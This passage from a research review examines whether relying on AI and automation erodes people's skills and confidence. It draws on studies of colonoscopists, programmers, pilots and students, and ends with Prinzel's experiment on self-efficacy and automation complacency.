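Even if AI did cause the fall, skill decay is not the most likely reason. The doctors still did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and these 648 unaided examinations were not many fewer than the 795 before AI was introduced. Budzyń's group argues that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. It makes this argument to answer the objection that skill might have drifted over time for other reasons, but the argument is also a reason to doubt that the doctors forgot how to see adenomas. The group suggests that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, which would be a loss of effort or attention rather than skill. It cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during examinations with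 AI.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors were moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as getting a complete view of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmless if hospitals preserve the skills needed when AI fails. This is a reasonable account of what might happen with good AI, but these doctors didn't find more with AI than they used to find alone. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

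Later evidence mostly suggests that doctors don't lose skill by working with AI. In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 examinations, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the data came from one hospital, that none of the doctors were beginners and that the team included developers of the AI system.

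*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest follow-up, a Norwegian trial that shared an investigator, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth, or polyp, at least 5 millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. After adjustment where needed, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

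The Norwegian design is better because the same doctors worked through all three periods and the researchers planned the comparison in advance. But the results don't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which are probably the easiest to miss when attention slips. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors there may have been missing mostly less serious ones.

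*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only the Polish study. Given the later results, it seems more likely than not that a few months with this kind of AI does little lasting damage to an experienced doctor's skill. There is much less evidence about doctors who have used the AI since training.

### Skills that people never learn

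People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills that their older colleagues are at risk of losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic, which makes AI models that write code. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

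The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The gap was statistically significant (p = .01) and widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which was probably good practice. People also need to be able to find errors when they check code that an AI has written.

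The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the assistant. Today's coding agents let people hand over a whole task with much less typing, and Shen and Tamkin expect people who use them to learn even less.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write all the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four kept asking it to check or fix their code. They were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest score, 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they scored 65% in 22 minutes. Two had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%.

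These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better programmers. People were randomly assigned only to have the assistant or not, so the experiment supports only the overall difference between those two groups. That difference is in how much people learned in about half an hour, so it doesn't show that the programmers lost any skill. Those who used AI presumably knew more about Trio afterwards than before, like the new pilot in the example who improves slowly.

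It is harder to test whether such differences last. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao distinguishes people who use AI in place of practice from those who use it alongside practice, because both can submit equally good work while differing in skill. The site doesn't enforce restrictions on AI, but the major international contests ban it and supervise entrants in person. Yao's findings are consistent with those contests admitting people who kept practising and excluding those who let AI replace practice. We would expect this if the results of the programmers' trial carry over to real careers, but Yao observed how people chose to use AI and did not assign them to use it in a particular way.

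A skill that nobody learns may also stop being necessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. That depended on the technology getting better at handling its own failures. A pilot still needs to know how to fly if the autopilot hands back control when its sensors fail.

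### Giving up sooner

Brief help from AI may also make people try less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some worked on problems with an AI assistant that could give them the answers, and the rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

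| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with an initial test | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first fractions experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. When Liu's group repeated the experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available and excluded people by that score instead. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = .24). In the reading experiment, both differences were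 significant.

After the repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. People who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the results for those who never had AI. Copying answers may not explain this difference, because people again chose how to use the assistant. Those who had it but said they didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Not using an available assistant can hardly have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or motivated from the start. The initial test had only three easy problems, so it could have missed this.

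Liu's group treats skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty, but people are surely more likely to skip a problem when they can't see how to solve it. The AI group had also done less of the practice themselves, so some of them may have learned less. Skipping also explains only part of the difference in results. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 9 percentage points more problems and solved 17 points fewer. Solving all the extra problems they skipped would have closed only about half the gap, and the proportion is similar in the other two experiments. The rest of the gap comes from problems that people attempted and got wrong, through carelessness or lack of practice.

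The researchers offer two explanations for giving up. People who have just received instant answers may come to feel that working alone takes too long. They may also miss the chance to find out what they can do, which Bandura would call a lack of mastery experiences. The second explanation requires a change in confidence. Paying people for correct answers could help distinguish the two, because payment should get people who are only impatient to keep going but have less effect on those who think they can't succeed.

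The AI sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterwards. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or grow with daily use. The effect could be much weaker for a pilot or a doctor, who has strong reasons to try.

### What the researchers asked about confidence

Bainbridge thought that skill and confidence were connected, because skilled operators know that they can take over if they have to. She knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless a manager was there. The studies of lost skill did little to test this connection, because none of them analysed how confident people were in their own ability. Casner's group asked pilots how often they practised and what they were thinking about, the Polish and Norwegian researchers recorded what doctors found, and Liu's group analysed skipping and correct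 answers.

Shen and Tamkin came closest to measuring confidence in working without AI. They asked programmers how much they had learned, and those without AI correctly reported learning more. The AI users had found the tasks easier, but they found the quiz about as hard as the others did. These answers suggest that the AI users had some idea of what they had missed, at least once the quiz was over. They don't show how confident the AI users would have been, before the quiz, about using Trio on their own.

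## Whether confidence falls when skill does

Airline pilots often know that their hand-flying has got worse but still think it is good enough. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, tested 30 pilots from US airlines in a simulator during their regular training. Without a briefing, they flew five manoeuvres on the basic instruments alone, with no flight director, automatic throttle or navigation computer. An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 met the standard for the US airline transport pilot certificate. A 3 met only the standard for basic instrument flying and meant the pilot made minor deviations but promptly corrected them.

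The average grade fell short of 4 on every manoeuvre. Pilots did best on take-offs, averaging 3.2, and worst on holding (flying a fixed pattern while waiting for clearance), averaging below 2.4. A grade of 2 meant major deviations lasting more than 10 seconds.

Gillen also surveyed the pilots. All 30 agreed that they could fly a take-off, an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on the basic instruments alone, and 53% agreed strongly. Yet 79% agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined over time. They seem to have noticed the decline but underestimated it.

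Gillen concluded that the pilots had a false sense of confidence, partly because their answers did not correlate with their grades. This is probably right, but the survey question was vague. A pilot who earns a 3 has still flown the manoeuvre, though untidily, and a pilot who only "somewhat agreed" may have expected to fly it that way. Every pilot also gave one of the same two answers, so the answers could only roughly separate better pilots from worse ones. Asking the pilots to predict their grades would have been a better test.

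The pilots may have misjudged their skill because of how they practised. Most said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and 79% said they often practised basic instrument skills. But a pilot flying by hand can still follow the flight director, and the question about flying below 10,000 feet did not distinguish this from using the basic instruments alone. Flying by hand with the flight director on would let pilots succeed regularly without using the skill that Gillen tested. Bandura calls such successes mastery experiences, but these would come from an easier task.

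Many people in other jobs also suspect that their skills are at risk. Lenharo cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. In a study covered by Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026), workers acknowledged a gap between how skilled they looked and how skilled they were. But people can worry about their skills in general and still be overconfident about a particular task, as the pilots were.

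### Knowing that one is rusty but not where

*Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983) examined how well people judge skills that have faded from disuse alone, without automation. It followed employees of the US aviation regulator who had recently earned private pilot certificates. Of the 42 who started, 21 were still available for the last flight test. By then they had gone an average of more than five months without flying, and they flew significantly worse than at certification on every task except one that involved using a checklist.

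At the eight-month test, the pilots rated how well they expected to fly and then, after landing, how well they had flown. Their predictions correlated .50 with their overall performance, and their ratings afterwards correlated .69. On individual tasks, the correlations ranged from −.10 to .69 and averaged .36.

"Negligible", the abstract's word for the pilots' ability to judge specific tasks, is too harsh. A correlation of .36 is modest, but about the same as the average correlation between self-efficacy and performance at work. Some of the difference between .36 and the overall figures may come from how performance was measured. A gust can spoil a single crosswind landing, whereas an error rate across a whole flight averages out much of this bad luck, so it is easier to predict.

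Even so, pilots seem to have known roughly how rusty they were without knowing which tasks they were rusty at. Childs and colleagues point out that private pilots largely had to decide for themselves what further training they needed. A pilot who correctly feels out of practice may therefore spend an hour on landings despite being weaker at radio navigation.

We can't tell from correlations whether the pilots were overconfident. Suppose three pilots predict scores of 90, 80 and 70 and then score 60, 50 and 40. The correlation is 1 because the predictions put the pilots in the right order, but each pilot overestimated by 30 points. Childs and colleagues tested whether the rustier pilots knew they were rustier than the others. They would have needed predictions on the same scale as the scores to find out whether the pilots as a group underestimated their loss.

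### Overestimating work done with AI

Some evidence suggests that people who use AI overestimate how good the result is. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from finding 20% of 150 to maximising a profit under several constraints. On the profit problem in the last survey, 93.8% believed the solution was correct, but 47.8% of the solutions were.

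These two figures probably describe different groups. The researchers asked only the people who had used ChatGPT whether they thought the solution was correct, and 93.8% fits 15 people out of 16, while 47.8% fits 11 out of all 23. If so, the real gap could be smaller than 46 points. But even if all 11 correct solutions came from the 16 ChatGPT users, only 69% of them were right, so at least a quarter thought a wrong solution was correct.

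This is overconfidence about an answer that ChatGPT helped to produce. A person could overrate such an answer and still judge accurately that they couldn't solve the problem alone. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, for example, were fairly realistic about themselves, since those who had used AI reported learning less. Neither study tested for overconfidence about unaided skill, which would require letting people work with AI for some time, asking them to predict their score on a test without it, and then giving them that test.

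### Evidence that confidence falls

*From Tool to Crutch* provides the strongest long-term evidence. It surveyed 356 PhD students at nine Chinese universities three times between March 2024 and January 2025. Students reported how dependent they were on AI in their behaviour, their emotions and the functions they used it for. They also reported their academic self-efficacy and how far they had formed and carried out new research ideas.

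The researchers used a cross-lagged analysis, which predicts each measure from the earlier values of all of them. In simplified form, the equation for self-efficacy is:

later self-efficacy = a × earlier self-efficacy + b × earlier AI dependence

The estimates of b ranged from −.17 to −.24. These are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students differ. If two students had the same self-efficacy in the first survey, but one was a standard deviation more dependent on AI, we would expect that student's self-efficacy to be about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the other's by the next survey. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference would be 2 points. This is small, but it could grow if the same thing happened between every pair of surveys.

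Low confidence might have caused some of the dependence. Including earlier self-efficacy in the equation addresses this better than any one-time survey could, but not completely. A student who has always doubted themselves, and therefore leans heavily on AI, might fill in the first survey after a good week and rate themselves highly, then return to their usual level by the next survey. In the analysis, this student would look like someone whose dependence lowered their confidence, though their usual level of confidence never changed. A research project that is going badly could also make a student depend on AI now and doubt themselves later.

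Hümmer and colleagues asked more directly about working alone. The share of participants who were confident that they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0% in the first survey to 85.7% in the second and 72.7% in the third. The share who were confident that they could check whether a solution to a difficult problem was correct rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%. Everyone in the first and last surveys thought they could solve simple problems alone. Over the same six months, the share using AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%.

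This apparently large effect is uncertain because the samples were small and contained different people each time. The first survey had 21 participants, the second 36 and the third 23, and not everyone answered every question. The fall from 90.0% to 72.7% is a change from 18 out of 20 people to 16 out of 22. If we treat these as separate groups, the 95% range for the change runs from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 40. The share of students also rose from 43% to 61%, and students may be less sure of themselves than academic staff.

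The share of participants who rated the profit problem as complex, the hardest rating for problems they thought solvable, also rose from 32% in the first survey to 61% in the last. The problem had not changed, so either people had come to find it more daunting or the new participants were worse at this kind of mathematics. The researchers did not compare heavy users with light users, so they can't tell whether AI lowered people's confidence or people who felt less able turned to AI.

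There was also no comparison group, and having one can change a study's conclusion. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people planned four events, and some of them received AI advice on the middle two. Their confidence in their own planning fell between the first event and the last, but it fell just as much among people who received no advice. If everyone had received advice, AI would have seemed the obvious cause of the decline.

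Professionals have themselves described losing confidence. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied 42 people in cancer care for a year as their hospitals introduced software that drafts radiation treatment plans. The group included 15 radiation oncologists (the doctors in charge of treatment), dosimetrists (who work out the details of each plan), physicists and administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which participants talked through their work as they did it.

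Planning became 15% faster, the plans improved slightly and staff at first reported feeling more confident. After a few months, some began to say their intuition was "rusting". One dosimetrist who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. A physicist who always checked the software's plans admitted sometimes doubting their own judgement when they disagreed with it.

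The hospitals chose to introduce the software, so low confidence did not cause the staff to start using it. This is an advantage over most studies of students, though doubt may still have led some people to accept more of the software's plans. The measurement is weak because Ehsan and colleagues relied mainly on self-reports, and their only test of planning without the software was an informal exercise with a couple of dosimetrists. People also discussed these worries together in workshops, where one participant's remark could change how others saw their own experience, and the researchers report that this happened at least once. This may have helped people notice a real loss, but it makes the number of people who mentioned one hard to interpret.

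According to Ehsan and colleagues, veterans seemed to know when to distrust the software, while some newer staff developed a false sense of security even in complex cases. Unlike a newcomer, a senior doctor can compare the present with a time before the software and feel that something is missing.

Baldeo's 2026 study of 1,923 working adults, much larger than the studies above, linked greater reliance on AI to lower confidence. AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence* reports that Baldeo recruited participants through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations in order to find people who already used AI in their daily work. The study can therefore compare people who rely on AI more with people who rely on it less, but it can't show how either group would have felt without AI. Unsure people may rely on it more. Baldeo's own firm,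 ID Quotient Advisory Group, presented the study as evidence that AI is neither harmful nor helpful in itself and works best as a "thought partner". The firm has a commercial interest in how people read the results, though its interpretation is compatible with a link between reliance and low confidence.

Young adults who feel dependent on AI also mention losing confidence. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent. Some participants wrote that their abilities had declined and that they then felt inadequate, while others described this happening to people they knew. The accounts do not show how much confidence anyone lost or how common the experience is.

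The questionnaire answers suggest that some people in the dependent group may have doubted themselves before they came to depend on chatbots. The group was more likely to say that the way the chatbot validated their thoughts and feelings influenced their use. People who are already unsure of themselves would presumably value this reassurance most. But the group was also more likely to use chatbots to improve their abilities, so at least some of them probably still wanted to learn.

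### Confidence with AI and confidence without it

Other surveys have found that people who depend more on AI have more confidence. Alqahtani (2026), in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, surveyed 227 students at three universities in Riyadh. After adjustment for daily AI use, gender, age, year and subject, students who were one standard deviation more dependent on AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on self-efficacy (uncertainty range .11 to .39). The doctoral study found an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction.

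This result is especially odd because Alqahtani measured dependence with nine statements that included having difficulty with academic tasks without AI and feeling less confident without its confirmation. Students who agreed more strongly with such statements still reported greater confidence in their academic ability.

The most likely explanation is that the students were thinking of their ability with AI. The self-efficacy questions asked about managing academic challenges and reaching academic goals, without saying whether AI would be available. Most students can use it for most of their work, so a student who depends on it can honestly say that they expect to do well. Alqahtani similarly argues that such confidence needn't reflect greater ability to work independently. Another possibility is that some students tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, which would raise both of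 their scores.

Suppose a student rates their confidence at 75 out of 100 with AI and 60 without it, and a year later at 90 and 45. A researcher who asks only about working with AI finds a rise of 15 points, and one who asks only about working without it finds a fall of 15. If the question doesn't specify, the answer depends on which situation the student has in mind. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they word the question.

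*Delegating Before Learning* (2026) suggests how the two kinds of confidence diverge. When a student sends an email that AI wrote and gets a friendly reply, the student learns only that the AI writes good emails. With practice, the student gets better at getting good emails from the AI. That skill is useful and a reasonable source of confidence, but it doesn't help when the student has to write alone. As with the pilot and the autopilot, this explanation assumes that the student credits the AI.

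Confidence in working alone might also rise for good reason if the AI helps people learn. *Delegating Before Learning* cites earlier work in which students were more confident in their own writing after using support that guided their writing without doing it for them. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), people who used AI only for ideas gained 11.1 points in writing self-efficacy between two writing sessions, compared with 1.3 points for people without AI. People who had AI help with their sentences lost 5.7 points, and those who could use it for everything barely changed. But the groups were so small that one person could change the result, and much of the gain in the ideas group came from a single participant. In the sentence group, all five people lost confidence.

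A larger experiment found a similar difference between ways of using AI, though the better way mostly avoided harm rather than bringing a benefit. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes a study of about 270 professionals who completed writing tasks with and without AI. Those who copied its answers felt nearly 20% less ownership of the work, and when they went back to writing without AI, they were 21% less satisfied with the results. Those who used AI to develop their own ideas gave ratings similar to those for work done without it.

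Confidence can fall within a single session too. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with an AI, and their trust in it generally rose while their self-efficacy tended to decline. People whose self-efficacy kept falling were more likely to edit passively. Losing confidence may have led them to contribute less, or the other way around.

### Testing self-efficacy as a mediator

Some researchers have tested whether self-efficacy mediates the effects of AI use. Feng and Sudiarta, in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Supported Learning Collaboration*, surveyed 212 students at two universities in central China. They asked the students how much AI was involved in their learning, how hard they found it to study independently, and how anxious they felt about reading and writing without AI. The questions about studying and anxiety specified working independently or without AI, which avoids the ambiguity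 in the Riyadh survey.

Students who used AI more reported lower self-efficacy (path coefficient .529), and lower self-efficacy was related to greater anxiety about reading alone (.356 after accounting for AI use). The indirect effect of AI use on reading anxiety through self-efficacy was therefore .529 × .356 = .188. The direct link between AI use and reading anxiety was .294, so self-efficacy accounted statistically for 39% of the total of .482. For writing anxiety, the indirect effect was .183, or 35% of the total.

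These figures assume that AI use comes first, self-efficacy second and anxiety last. The survey asked about all three at the same time, so the data can't show their order. The table illustrates this by using Feng and Sudiarta's published correlations to calculate the indirect effect for three possible orders. Feng and Sudiarta tested only the order in the top row.

| Assumed order | First path | Second path | Indirect effect |
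|---|---|---|---|
| AI use → low self-efficacy → reading anxiety | .529 | .356 | .188 |
| Low self-efficacy → AI use → reading anxiety | .529 | .294 | .156 |
| Reading anxiety → AI use → low self-efficacy | .482 | .368 | .177 |

In the second row, students who doubt themselves turn to AI, and using it makes them anxious about reading alone. In the third, students who already dread long texts use AI to get through them and then lose faith in their ability to study. All three models reproduce the original correlations exactly, so the survey gives no reason to prefer one. The indirect effects differ slightly in size, but a larger effect is not more likely to be the true one. Statistical significance indicates that the correlations are unlikely to be accidents of sampling, which would be equally true if the causation ran the other way.

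Researchers have placed self-efficacy both before and after dependence on AI. In *AI Dependency, Academic Self-Efficacy, and Depressive Symptoms Among Medical Students*, it comes after dependence and leads to depressive symptoms. *Supportive University Climate and AI Dependence Among Undergraduates* places it before dependence. In that paper, a supportive university goes with higher self-efficacy, which goes with more self-control and so with less dependence on AI. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* also treats low self-efficacy as a risk factor for dependence, because students who expect to fail look for outside help. The first two papers acknowledge that the reverse order is plausible.

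Doubt may lead people to use AI, and using AI may add to their doubt. Alqahtani describes a survey of 428 college students that measured variables at different times and found that students with higher self-efficacy depended less on AI. The doctoral study found that higher dependence was followed by lower self-efficacy. Together, these results are consistent with both effects, although they come from different students and questionnaires.

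The doctoral study is also the best of the mediation tests, because it measured the same students three times. Self-efficacy predicted later innovation with coefficients of .10 to .16. The indirect effect of dependence through self-efficacy was −.03, about the product of typical values for the two paths (−.20 × .15). Dependence itself predicted innovation with coefficients of −.25 to −.27, roughly nine times the indirect effect. So even if dependence lowers confidence and lower confidence then reduces innovation, changes in confidence explain only a small part of why dependent students reported fewer new ideas. Lost skill or less interest in developing ideas could explain much more.

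Anxiety, depressive symptoms and students' own reports of innovation may matter, but none of these outcomes measures skill, so we can't use them to determine whether lower confidence makes people perform worse when the machine is gone. All the participants were also students, and *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) identifies a particular need for studies that follow adults and professionals over time.

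### The loop over several periods

If self-doubt makes operators rely more on automation, and that reliance increases their doubt, small effects could become large. How large depends on whether operators notice that they have lost skill.

Take two invented operators who both start with a skill of 90 out of 100 and a confidence of 90. Their trust in the machine never changes, so only their confidence affects how much they use it. In each period of, say, six months, they do this share of the work by hand:

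share done by hand = confidence / 200

Their skill then changes according to the same kind of equation as before, with larger constants because each period is longer:

next skill = skill + 0.5 × share by hand × (100 − skill) − 0.2 × (1 − share by hand) × skill

The first operator's confidence always matches their skill at the start of each period, while the second operator's stays at 90. In the first period, both do 45% of the work by hand, gain 2.25 points of skill from practice and lose 9.9 from disuse, which leaves their skill at about 82. The first operator's confidence then drops to 82, so they do 41% of the work by hand in the next period, while the second operator continues at 45%.

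| After period | First operator: skill and confidence | First operator: share by hand in that period | Second operator: skill | Second operator: excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | | 90 | 0 |
| 1 | 82 | 45% | 82 | 8 |
| 2 | 76 | 41% | 77 | 13 |
| 3 | 71 | 38% | 74 | 16 |
| 5 | 64 | 34% | 70 | 20 |
| 10 | 53 | 27% | 68 | 22 |
| Eventually | 33 | 17% | 67 | 23 |

An operator who judges their own skill accurately ends up much less skilled than an overconfident one. Each loss of skill lowers their confidence, so they practise less and lose more skill. The overconfident operator keeps practising because they overestimate their skill, so it stops falling sooner.

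Which operator is more dangerous depends on how much skill the job demands. After ten periods, only the second operator can handle a failure that requires a skill of 60. Neither can handle one that requires 80, but the first operator knows this and might call for help in time, whereas the second will expect to succeed.

Overconfidence protects skill in this example only because operators choose how much to do by hand. If the employer required both of them to leave 90% of the work to the machine, confidence would have no effect on practice, and both would have a skill of about 27 after ten periods. The first operator would know this, but the second would still have a confidence of 90, which is 63 points too high. Airline pilots are probably between these two cases, since they choose when to fly by hand but only within their airline's rules.

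Real confidence also probably follows skill only in part. In Gao and Lee's model, operators learn about their own ability only while working by hand, so those who use the machine most would be the slowest to notice a loss. Someone might therefore resemble the second operator for years and then have one frightening manual landing. If their confidence then dropped from 90 to their true skill of 68, the share they chose to do by hand would fall from 45% to 34%. They would then follow the first operator's path, and their skill would start falling again.

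## How too little or too much confidence leads to errors

A person's confidence affects safety only through what they do. An operator who doubts their own ability may take over late, defer to a machine that is wrong, or avoid manual work. They may also leave the machine unchecked because they assume it will catch a fault before they would. An operator who is too confident may overrule a machine that is right, or refuse its help when they are overloaded.

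The same mistake can have different causes. A pilot who takes over late may have doubted their own ability, trusted the autopilot or not noticed the problem. To show that confidence caused the mistake, researchers need to know how confident the person was as well as what went wrong.

### When giving way is a mistake

People who doubt themselves are more likely to follow a machine's advice, as Chong and colleagues found with chess puzzles. This tends to add errors when the person is more accurate than the machine, and to prevent them when the machine is more accurate. A passport officer who would judge 900 of 1,000 travellers correctly alone would make 200 errors instead of 100 by always following software that judges 800 correctly. If the officer would judge 800 correctly and the software 900, always following the software would cut the officer's errors from 200 to 100.

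Low confidence can therefore prevent errors when the machine is better than the person. The danger is that people start to defer to it out of habit. Even an officer who is less accurate than the software overall should overrule it when the two faces are plainly different.

Automation bias can also affect people who don't doubt themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. A confident officer who always looks at the software's answer first might still make this mistake.

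### Complacency within 20 minutes

People can also monitor automation poorly without doubting themselves. Prinzel describes an early experiment on complacency in which Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people direct simulated air traffic for two hours. Some had an automatic aid that helped prevent collisions, and it failed once early in the session and once late. They responded faster to the second failure, although they should have responded more slowly if they had grown complacent.

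Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) suspected that complacency takes longer to develop and that people with only one task have little reason to neglect it. They had participants do three tasks at once in four half-hour sessions: keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick, move fuel between tanks and watch for malfunctions. An automatic system corrected most malfunctions, and participants had to catch the rest. The system corrected a constant 87.5% for some participants and a constant 56.25% for others. For the remaining participants, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

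People monitored the system worse when its reliability stayed constant, and the problem appeared after only 20 minutes. They did as badly with a system that missed almost half the malfunctions as with one that missed an eighth. High reliability therefore doesn't fully explain the complacency in this experiment. Prinzel explains it with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an early impression of something and then stop questioning it. People may reconsider that impression when a machine's reliability keeps changing.

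In 1997 the same three researchers moved the monitoring task to the centre of the screen. People still missed failures when reliability was constant, so the task's position was not the main problem.

Some of this neglect may be sensible. Prinzel's *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (2002) describes complacency as a natural result of using automation that usually works. Checking the gauges also takes attention away from the joystick and the fuel. Checking less becomes a mistake when the harm from missed failures outweighs the improvement in the other tasks.

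### Prinzel's experiment

Prinzel wanted to know whether people with low self-efficacy are more prone to complacency. He expected them to trust the automation more and so check it less. He also expected confident people to refuse help when they were busy.

His 30 participants were aged 18 to 39 and had at most 110 hours of flying experience. Six had qualified to fly in good visibility, 20 were working towards a private licence, and four had only used a computer flight simulator. The participants began with a half-hour vigilance test. A pair of white lines appeared on a screen 30 times a minute, and participants had to press the space bar when they noticed that the lines were 2 millimetres taller than usual, which happened about once a minute.

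Nobody told participants how well they had done. They then filled in questionnaires about their confidence in doing the task, and Prinzel split them at the median into high and low self-efficacy groups. The two groups had detected the taller lines equally well.

A week later, participants returned for four half-hour sessions over two days, with the same three kinds of task that Parasuraman's team had used. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the automation missed one, a pointer moved away from the centre of its gauge but a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. Under constant reliability, the automation missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. Under variable reliability, it alternated between missing two and missing seven. Prinzel also varied the difficulty of the tasks, and participants could hand the joystick task to automation.

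He scored monitoring with a measure of sensitivity called A′:

A′ = (share of failures detected + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The high group averaged 0.89 and the low group 0.74. Someone who never raised a false alarm would score 0.89 by catching 78% of the failures and 0.74 by catching 48%. Averaged over both groups, sensitivity was 0.86 under variable reliability and 0.77 under constant reliability.

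The low group's score under constant reliability was significantly worse than the other three scores, which did not differ significantly from one another. Prinzel calls self-efficacy a moderator because of this interaction. He did not test whether using the automation changed self-efficacy.

| | Low self-efficacy | High self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity (A′) | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Handed over the joystick task under high workload | 87% | 0% |
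| Average workload rating, out of 100 | 58.0 | 62.7 |
| Error in fuel levels | 48.9 | 52.3 |

The groups differed even more in their use of help. Under high workload, 87% of the low group handed over the joystick task, while nobody in the high group did. The low group rated the harder condition as less demanding than the easier one, probably because most of them had handed over a third of their work. Since the average rating for the harder condition was 67.5 across both groups, the high group's average must have been about 77 or more.

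### How much the experiment can show

Prinzel calls self-efficacy a "double-edged sword" because confident people monitored better but refused help. His evidence that refusing help did harm is weak. He writes that the low self-efficacy group did significantly better than the high self-efficacy group under high workload, but he doesn't give each group's detection scores at each level of difficulty. The low group was 0.15 behind on average. If it was ahead in the harder condition, and both conditions counted equally, it must have been more than 0.30 behind in the easier one. This is possible, but such a large reversal should be reported with figures.

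The two groups' errors on the fuel task did not differ significantly, so the confident participants seem to have managed the extra work, though they found it demanding. Prinzel does not report how well anyone did on the joystick task. Refusing help is a mistake only if performance suffers or the person has no spare capacity to handle an emergency, and he did not show either.

The evidence that low self-efficacy weakens monitoring is better, but it has problems too. One is that the effect is implausibly large. The test comparing the groups gave an F value of 247.82 with 1 and 28 degrees of freedom. The share of the variation between people that the groups account for is therefore:

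247.82 / (247.82 + 28) = 0.90

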